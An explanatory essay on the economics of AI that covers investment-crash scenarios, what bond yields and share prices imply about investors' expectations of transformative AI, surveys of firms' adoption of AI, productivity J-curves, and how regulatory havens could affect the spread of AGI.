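Large investors can lose nearly everything without stopping the technology they paid for. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone then needed. 冀 mentions that boom and the American energy boom of the 2010s as examples of a familiar sequence in which companies invest too much, pile up debt and begin to default. Global Crossing, which had built a fibre network across several continents, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. The cables went on carrying traffic for new owners who had paid far less for them. The share of American adults using the internet also kept growing, from about half in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2010.

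A crash can help a technology spread. An owner who paid $1.3 trillion needs $343 billion a year for five years to earn a 10% return. If a crash let someone buy the same new assets for 30% of that price, they would need only $103 billion a year and could charge customers much less.

This comparison is too hopeful in one respect, because AI chips don't last for decades as fibre does. If chips last five years and companies have bought them at a steady pace, two years without new orders would shrink the stock by 40%. Buildings and grid connections would survive, and when investment resumed, new chips would be cheaper than the old ones were. But for a few years AI might become scarcer, which did not happen with bandwidth after 2002. Firms that had rebuilt their work around AI would have to pay more for it or bring people back.

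The timing of a crash would matter as much as the size of the losses. OpenAI needs new money from investors to keep developing its models, and Bahure cites a projection that it will lose about $14 billion in 2026. If investors stopped providing that money before anyone had built AGI, the work would probably slow down and move to companies like Alphabet, which can pay for research from other profits. If AGI already existed, employers who could use it to replace large numbers of clerks would still want it after the crash, so whoever bought the bankrupt data centres would have customers.

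## What bond and share prices say about investors' expectations

People can lend to Amazon without a view on whether AI will transform the economy, as long as they believe Amazon will repay them. Government bond yields may be better evidence of whether investors expect that transformation, because the interest savers demand depends partly on how rich they expect to be. If investors were sure that AGI would soon spread through every sector, they should be demanding far more interest than they do.

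The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online essay in January 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so anyone can look up the real yield, which is the return investors require on top of inflation.

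### Why a richer future means higher interest rates

Suppose someone is deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate *r*. Next year they will have 1 + *r* dollars to spend, but each will be worth less to them than a dollar today. Impatience lowers the value of each dollar by a fraction *d*. They may also be richer by then, and an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Let *g* be the growth rate of their consumption, and let *c* be the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when they consume 1% more.

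A dollar next year is then worth about 1 − *d* − *cg* of today's dollars. Saving is just worthwhile when (1 + *r*)(1 − *d* − *cg*) = 1, which for small numbers gives

*r* = *d* + *cg*.

With *d* at 1% and *c* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, growth of 10% gives 11%, and explosive growth of 30% would give 31%. Rates would rise even if savers didn't know the formula. If most people expected to be much richer soon, few would want to save and many would want to borrow, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

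Fear of extinction has the same effect. Someone who sees a 5% chance each year that nobody will be alive to spend their savings has a *d* of 6% instead of 1%. With growth of 2%, they would want 8% interest. Chow and colleagues therefore expect transformative AI to raise real rates whether it goes well or badly. They found almost no direct evidence of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

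At the end of 2022 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They pointed out that anyone who believed markets were wrong could profit by betting on higher rates. That bet would have paid off, since the ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% by December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). But rates can rise for many reasons, so this does not show that AI was the cause.

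### How much a low yield rules out

With a real yield of 2.91%, the formula gives expected growth of 1.9% a year, which is ordinary. But it assumes that investors are certain about growth, and allowing for uncertainty changes the answer a great deal.

At a real yield of 3%, a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years costs 41 cents. Suppose investors now see a one-in-ten chance that by then they will be hundreds of times richer, or dead. In either case the dollar would be worth almost nothing to them, so they would pay about 37 cents for the bond, a tenth less than before, and its yield would rise only to 3.4%.

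| What investors expect over 30 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year throughout | 3.0% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that the dollar will be worth almost nothing to them | 3.4% |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 5.4% |
| Certain growth of 2% for ten years, then 30% | about 21% |

Today's yields are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole are not confident of explosive growth, but we can't easily tell from them whether investors give it a 10% chance or none.

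The formula has also been badly wrong before. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. With the same values of *d* and *c*, the formula implies that its buyers expected to become 3.4% poorer every year for half a century. More likely, they were paying for safety, which the formula leaves out. Chow and colleagues show that higher real yields have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found a weak or negative relationship.

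Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that growth "is not really one thing". If growth gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar is worth less to them, but it may keep its value if growth brings new goods. For example, someone who expects AI to produce an expensive cure for dementia has a reason to save for it.

It is also unclear who would correct a wrong price. A reader of Chow and colleagues argues that fund managers earn money by finding mispriced shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. A trader who correctly bet on extinction could not collect the winnings, and one who bet on explosive growth would profit only if other investors changed their minds while extra money was still valuable.

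### Why share prices are harder to read

A share's price depends on interest rates as well as profits, so the high prices of AI companies' shares don't by themselves show that investors expect AGI. If investors require a return of 7%, a share that will pay $5 next year, with dividends that grow by 2% a year for ever, is worth $5 / (0.07 − 0.02) = $100. If AI raises growth to 10%, both for the dividends and for the whole economy, the required return rises too, by an amount that depends on *c*. With *c* at 1, it rises by the same eight points, to 15%, and the share is still worth $100. With *c* at 2, it rises by 16 points, to 23%, and the price falls to about $38. So good news about AI could lower share prices, even if companies earned much more.

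Investors may also pay high prices for AI shares out of fear. Chen (2026) models this in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper to his specification. In the main example, an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving that household 25% poorer. AI shares would do well when the household needed money, so it buys them as insurance and pays more than their expected profits alone would justify. With a 1% chance of such a breakthrough each year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. Investors might therefore buy AI shares whether they dread AGI or look forward to it.

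### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Many things affect the level of bond yields, so it may be easier to learn from how yields change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If AI progress made investors expect faster growth or fear extinction, yields should have risen.

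Instead, bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began two or three weeks before a model's release. News may have leaked, as outside testers had early access to some of the models.

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. The median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the forecast date moved earlier.

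Yields move every day and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi used three tests to judge whether the pattern could be chance. In the first, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and counted how often those dates produced changes as extreme as the real ones. But one company's release may prompt another's, so real release dates are not quite random. In the second test, they therefore kept the real dates and shifted the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This required data from long after each release, so they left out releases after early July 2025. In the third, they checked whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward most.

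The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields and the test's other assumptions held. Researchers usually take a probability below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Andrews and Farboodi adjusted the probabilities because they tested bonds of many different lengths.

| Test | Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
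|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Random dates | Forecast moved closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Random dates | Forecast moved away | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted bond data | All | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Shifted bond data | Forecast moved closer | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Shifted bond data | Forecast moved away | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size of forecast change | All | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and much weaker for the longer one. It does not depend on a single release, such as GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out two or three releases can make the result statistically insignificant, but yields still fall around the rest. Yields also fall when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern.

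Andrews and Farboodi then used a standard model to infer from the fall in yields how investors' beliefs had changed. With *c* set to 2, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

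They think these numbers are surprisingly large, and the history of yields is another reason to doubt them. Thirty lasting falls of about 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points, but the ten-year real yield was slightly higher in December 2025, at about 1.85%, than at the end of 2022. Either much of the effect wore off after six weeks, or something else pushed yields up by about as much.

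### Could good news about AI lower interest rates?

It would be odd if better AI made investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations that avoid this conclusion.

Very unequal gains from AI could keep safe interest rates low even if growth rises. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and others save in safe bonds because they expect to become poorer. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less than this, because the rich have most influence on prices and would want to spend more today. But the rich may have little influence on the price of safe bonds if they mostly hold shares. It is also unsettled in theory whether rates would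 fall or rise, since in Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), competition for wealth pushes rates up well before any breakthrough.

Another explanation is a savings glut. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them wealthier, they would put more money into safe assets such as bonds. This would lower yields even if everyone expected to be better off.

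AI might also make government debt safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax. The fund manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, thinks AI could lower interest rates in the medium term partly for this reason. If investors were becoming less afraid of an American government default, one might expect the cost of insuring against it to fall around the releases, but it showed no strong pattern.

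None of these explanations shows why disappointing releases failed to raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the releases weren't really disappointing. The forecast on a different Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 points around the good releases and by 0.5 points even around the "bad" ones.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, makes the puzzle harder. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning outsiders could use them but not download them. He added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. Together, the 47 releases had almost no effect on yields.

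That is hard to explain if investors care only about how fast AI improves, because open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead more firms to borrow and invest. The main pattern in the other study was a difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer and those that didn't, but Björkegren finds no meaningful difference between the two groups. The increases around open releases are also less certain than the falls around closed ones. His 31-trading-day windows overlap so much that an average day falls into about two of them. It would be unwise to rely much on either pattern until there are more releases to study.

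### What the builders' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, study AI companies' own investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume that the companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, and calculate that the AI sector must have become about 2.7 times more productive to justify this spending.

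By itself this would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Industry forecasts suggest that companies also hope for further breakthroughs, so the model includes two more years, each with a 50% chance that productivity jumps by the same factor again. If both jumps happen, which has a one-in-four chance, the gain by 2030 is 58 points and AI makes up 39% of the economy. Long-term growth averages about 7% a year.

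If growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%, the real interest rate would rise by five percentage points under the formula with *c* at 1. In this model the safe rate rises by only half a point, because most of the growth comes from rare jumps and a safe bond is most useful in the years without one. Shares become riskier, and the extra return investors want for holding them instead of bonds rises by about 3 points. So bond yields of about 3% could be consistent with the boom that the technology industry expects.

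The spending is good evidence of growth only if the companies are right about their prospects. Windfall Trust calls this the central assumption in *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The spending would also be misleading if the companies were overspending to win a race. In the five-firm contest described earlier, the prize is worth $300 billion, but an economist who assumed that the firms would break even would infer from their spending that it was worth $500 billion.

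### Why real yields have risen

Real yields have nevertheless risen a long way, with the ten-year real yield up 1.06 percentage points in the year to December 2, 2026. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the 30-year real yield was already about 3% in August, close to an 18-year high. Ordinary yields, which include expected inflation, peaked in early October. The ordinary 30-year yield had fallen from 5.66% to 5.23% by November 25, according to *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (Dow Jones, 2026).

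Inflation explains little of the rise in bond yields. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that real yields accounted for 0.66 points of a 0.72-point rise in five-year yields in the month to September 25, and takes this as a sign that investors expect a stronger economy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave much the same explanation, according to Brown and Irwin (2026), in *What higher interest rates are telling us*. But real yields also rise when governments and companies borrow more than savers want to lend.

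The American government is running a deficit of about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP. In a poll reported in the Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), about 80% of finance economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to higher yields in rich countries. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), Robin Brooks argues that American data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the deficit as the cause of higher yields. He adds that politicians in Washington like to blame AI because it distracts from their own borrowing.

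AI companies' borrowing seems to raise government bond yields slightly. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study of 14 bond issues by the five largest AI borrowers since January 2023. On the days these companies announced new bonds, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more than on other days. If all 14 rises had lasted, they would have added about half a percentage point in nearly four years. In the first nine months of 2026, though, the five companies raised only a fifth as much from dollar bonds as the Treasury did from long-term bonds.

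*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and most of that fifth to expected growth rather than borrowing. A fifth of the past year's rise in the ten-year real yield is about 0.2 points. If *c* is 1, that would mean investors expect AI to raise annual growth by at most 0.2 points.

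Falls in AI shares have given conflicting evidence about these explanations. In October, ten-year yields dropped from over 5.3% to 5.1% as investors lost confidence in AI and moved into bonds. In November, AI shares fell again but yields hardly moved, which Brooks treats as further evidence against AI as the cause of high yields in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026). Neither episode is a clean test, because frightened investors buy government bonds regardless of what had been pushing yields up.

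The rise in yields can also be split into higher expected short-term rates and greater compensation for lending for a long time. Heavy government borrowing should mainly increase the compensation. Yet in three models described in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase, which fits stronger growth better than heavy borrowing. The deficit is probably still the largest single cause, but the evidence for growth is stronger than Brooks allows.

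Even if the whole rise of 1.06 points came from AI, it would not amount to a forecast of AGI in every sector. Bond yields could rise by the same amount whether investors are sure that growth will be one point faster over the next ten years or see about a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth starting almost at once.

The real yield on government bonds also doesn't show whether investors doubt the technology or its adoption. One investor might think AGI will never exist, while another expects it in 2030 but thinks licensing laws and slow-moving firms will hold growth to 3% for decades. With *d* at 1% and *c* at 1, the first would accept a real yield of 3% and the second would want no more than 4%. The yields they want differ by one percentage point, even though they disagree about whether AGI will ever exist.

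## How fast firms adopt AI that is already useful

Surveys of firms give more direct evidence about adoption than bond yields do, although they cover only today's AI. If competition pushes firms to adopt whatever works, useful AI should already be doing a growing share of their work. If adoption depends more on how quickly organisations can change, many firms should have AI but few should have changed much because of it.

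### How many firms use AI

The main official survey, run by the US Census Bureau, asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41% by early October. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee asked a chatbot to tidy up an email or a whole department depends on AI.

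Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Bureau previously asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The broader question then raised the figure to about 18%. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share of yes answers fell by 0.4 percentage points and then recovered, so the new term does not seem to have confused many respondents.

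Other counts are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but the data cover customers of Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich compares several measures in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), including a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which over a third of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. People can also use AI at work without their employer adopting it, so Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals.

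| What is counted | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI for work, US | Allen | 41% (November 2025) |
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Benaich, citing McKinsey | nearly 90% (mid-2026) |
| Firms that use AI, four countries | Yotzov and colleagues | 69% (published early 2026) |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI during the month | Benaich | 55.9% (September 2026) |
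| US employers that used AI in the past two weeks | Kent Applied, citing the Census Bureau | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| Executives' own use of AI | Yotzov and colleagues | 1.5 hours a week |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in firm size. The main Census figure counts a café and a supermarket chain equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper (2026), finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. The most sobering figure for anyone who expects rapid change is the hour and a half in the last row of the table, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

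### From having AI to depending on it

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates how deeply large companies use AI. An AI model scored the passages about AI in the annual reports that 510 American companies filed with the financial regulator between 2016 and 2025. Scores range from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business). The law forbids materially false statements in these reports, which makes them more reliable than press releases, but a firm that uses AI without mentioning it scores 1.

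In 2025, 11% of the firms scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning that they used AI in production and expected it to save or earn money. Only 5% had scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Two-thirds of the firms with those scores in 2025 are technology companies. Among software firms, 70% scored 5. No bank did, and 85% of banks were still at the "pilot" stage, with AI in particular products or processes but no emphasis on financial results. The sample includes only about 13 banks. Still, banks have plenty of money and work mostly with documents and data, so the gap isn't explained by a lack of money or a reliance on physical machinery.

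The share of work that people hand over to AI is harder to measure. For its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users of its AI model Claude to records of how they used it. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. This is an opinion about what AI will be able to do, not a measure of how much work people will hand over. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

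The usage records are more informative. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation took 13 rounds in Claude's chat products but a single request in Claude Code, a tool meant mainly for programmers. Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but they also delegated more across all kinds of output when the model was the same. So how much people delegate depends on their habits and the product as well as on what the model can do, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

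### Software, the fast case

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In 2025, its engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports. These figures measure different things, but both suggest very fast adoption.

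*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that software engineers' commits (saved changes to a program) rose fivefold in six months. A commit can be trivial, so this does not mean the engineers produced five times as much useful software.

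People have become the bottleneck in work with AI agents. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human. Even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now use 22% of their interactive sessions to manage agents, up from 10%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, though this is partly because Anthropic has grown. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%.

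Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the product and its staff feel constant pressure to use it. But software work suits AI at other companies too, because it is text, a computer can test much of it within minutes, and a firm can usually undo a mistake. Programmers also need no licence. Even so, only 45% of firms in the information sector, which includes software vendors, told the Census Bureau in March that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and no other broad sector had a higher rate.

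### Health care, a slow case that looks fast

Health care businesses are now about as likely to use AI as other businesses, despite the sector's reputation for adopting technology late. In the survey that ended on November 1, 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 25.0% of all businesses. But health care companies use AI less deeply than software companies do. Of the health care equipment and services companies that Yu and colleagues scored, a group that includes hospital chains and insurers, 6% had deeply integrated AI and 51% were at the pilot stage.

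Price is probably not the main obstacle. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the tasks businesses most often gave Claude through their own software tended to cost more than the tasks they gave it less often. The data leave out firms that found AI too expensive, but the researchers suggest that buyers care more about what a model can do than about its price. They also suggest that a model needs the right background information to do complex work, and that some firms may have to spend heavily on organising their data first. In a hospital, much of that information is in patients' records, which may be spread across several incompatible systems. American privacy law also generally requires a contract before an outside company can handle those records.

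People also have to spend time checking AI's work. In an invented example, a doctor spends 14 minutes of a 20-minute appointment with the patient and 6 minutes writing notes. AI writes the notes instantly, but the doctor is responsible for them and takes 2 minutes to read them. The appointment now takes 16 minutes. However good the software becomes at writing, the clinic can see at most 25% more patients, and only if it also changes the appointment schedule.

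The companies in *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty firms in health care and other industries, aimed generative AI partly at work of this kind, near-routine tasks that keep staff from more valuable ones. So the need for checking and reorganisation is probably the main limit on the AI that clinics use now. Liability and licensing would matter more if clinics let AI make clinical decisions, though none of these studies measures how much each factor contributes.

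Reorganisation is difficult elsewhere too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, finds that the most valuable uses often required new roles and ways of working. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic's surreal record of AI shaking up the workplace, to throw at your efficiency-obsessed boss") gives an example from law firms. AI can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers used to learn by writing. Firms therefore have juniors review the AI's drafts with senior lawyers, so some of the time the AI saves goes into training.

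### Why gains may not show at first

As firms adopt AI, their measured productivity will probably dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90. Official statistics count the ten workers' hours but not the new design they are producing, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. The next year all 100 return to normal work and output reaches 130. Productivity appears to jump by 44%, although the real improvement over the old system is 30%.

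More generally, if a share *s* of all work goes into reorganisation that the statistics ignore,

measured productivity = (1 − *s*) × true productivity.

This hides growth only while *s* is rising. Hiding one percentage point of growth a year for five years would require *s* to reach about 5%, which is conceivable. Hiding a single year of 30% growth would take 23% of all the work in the economy. The J-curve could therefore hide modest gains from today's AI, but it could not hide explosive growth for long.

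Evidence from 2026 mostly shows little or no effect of AI on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Yu and colleagues found no clear difference in revenue per employee between firms that use AI heavily and those that don't, but they did find a J-curve in profits. Technology firms with little or no AI had an average net profit margin of 14.4%, compared with 12.4% for those at the pilot stage and 17.4% for those with deep integration. However, these averages compare different firms over ten years, and companies such as Meta may have adopted AI heavily because they were already rich.

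Executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by an average of 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7%. Even if they are right, the productivity gain would be less than half a percentage point a year. That would be hard to detect in national statistics, because productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons.

Employment has barely changed either. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Yu and colleagues also see no large-scale contraction in employment, but their data end in 2025, before Oracle, Amazon and other technology companies announced tens of thousands of job cuts in early 2026,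 mostly citing AI.

Firms may be saving on hiring instead. According to Huxiu, two-thirds of the companies that Anthropic interviewed had reduced hiring because of AI, while only two had automated jobs and dismissed the people who held them. Reducing hiring saves money more slowly. If the employer of 100 clerks dismisses nobody, but a tenth of the remaining clerks leave each year and are not replaced, it saves $0.6 million in wages in the first year and spends $1 million running the AI. It therefore loses money that year even before counting the $8 million installation cost, which it recovers only in the eighth year instead of the second. It still gains about $15 million in today's money, instead of $42 million. But a rival that dismissed its clerks at once could undercut it for years, so firms may reduce staff gradually only as long as their competitors do too.

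Some of the gains also go to employees or are lost within the firm. One executive told Anthropic's interviewers that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Other employees sent colleagues long instructions that AI had written in seconds but that took ten minutes or more to understand.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

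Scientific research is one example of how speeding up one step with AI can move the bottleneck to the next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, writes that nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

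Suppose a laboratory used to produce ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI it produces fifteen but tests only eleven, because experiments are only slightly faster. Its backlog grows by four a month, and the number of results rises by 10% instead of 50%. But the laboratory can now test the eleven most promising hypotheses, so if AI is good at choosing them, discoveries could rise by more than 10%. The scientists were also estimating their own time savings, and people's estimates of this are not always accurate.

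Records of actual use show a similar pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI "may not yet be very good at" still constrain discovery. Better AI and laboratory robots would remove some of those constraints but not others, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow.

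### What present adoption implies for AGI

All these data describe AI that needs people to instruct and correct it, so slow adoption today is weak evidence about how fast firms would adopt AGI. If a Claude session at Anthropic lasts ten hours and the agent spends eight of them waiting for a person, doubling the agent's speed would only shorten the session to nine hours, but an agent that needed no help would finish in two. A firm could therefore see only small gains from better AI for years, then a large one once the AI no longer needed a person at each step. Some of the eight hours might remain even with AGI, because it might still have to wait for its owners to decide what they want.

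Fast adoption in software is equally weak evidence about regulated or physical work. Surgeons can't test and reverse their work in minutes, as programmers can, and AI that writes excellent code still can't do physical work such as laying bricks. Agriculture, transport and construction lag behind other sectors in AI adoption in the Census data, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

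The first two views therefore need a more specific test. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider that view if AI can complete weeks-long software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both would be important advances in what AI can do, but Narayanan and Kapoor could see both happen and still expect AI to spread slowly.

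A more useful measure would be how long most firms take to stop paying people to do a job once AI can do it to a professional standard, without human help and at a lower total cost, including installation. The job should be one that AI can legally do without new buildings or power lines, such as bookkeeping for small companies. A gap of a year or two would support the view that competition spreads AI quickly, while a gap of ten years or more would support the view that organisations determine how fast it spreads.

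New companies could shorten that gap even if the old ones never reorganised. One start-up in Anthropic's interviews said it would need four times as many employees without AI. If bookkeeping firms like that won most of their rivals' customers within a few years, the rivals' slowness to change would matter little.

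## Whether regulation and political opposition hold when rivals move ahead

A bookkeeping start-up with few employees can take customers from older firms only where the law lets it operate. If one country protected its bookkeepers' jobs, the start-up could open in another and sell its services from there. How long regulation could slow AGI therefore depends partly on what other countries allow.

### The regulatory-haven argument

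Rich countries already stop a lot of profitable building. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that legal limits on construction push housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of building. He still doubts that such limits would hold back AGI, because a single willing government could become a regulatory haven, permitting what others forbid in order to attract investment. His example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi partly by offering businesses favourable conditions.

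Suppose the United States refuses permission for the power plants and robot factories of an AI-run economy, and the UAE grants it. Investors then build in the UAE instead. The revenue is enormous compared with the UAE government's present budget, which gives it a strong reason to keep the rules favourable. If local incomes rise a hundredfold, voters elsewhere can see the difference, and their governments see a country that could soon afford a far larger army. Those governments can then permit the same industries or fall further behind.

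How soon they would feel this pressure depends on how fast the haven grows. The UAE's economy is roughly one-fiftieth the size of America's. If it grew by 30% a year and America's by 2%, it would take about 16 years to catch up. After five years, Emirati incomes would have nearly quadrupled, which American voters might well notice, but the UAE's economy would still be only about 7% the size of America's. If the UAE's output doubled every year instead, it would overtake America's in under six years.

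Shulman thinks opponents of nuclear power never faced this pressure. France gets much of its electricity from reactors, but it could not supply the whole world, and the savings were too small to change any country's fortunes. No country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. But every major power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman expects AGI to have some of the military appeal of nuclear weapons and a much larger economic effect than reactors.

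Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their work, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth. Training advanced AI takes so much computing power that governments could find the sites and restrict them. But as costs fall, more people can afford to try. If better software halves the computing power needed for training every year, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $8 million in five years. A rule aimed at billion-dollar projects would not cover it. Governments would find it easier to detect AGI at work across a whole economy than a training run of that size, because 100 million AI workers would still need something like 100 million chips.

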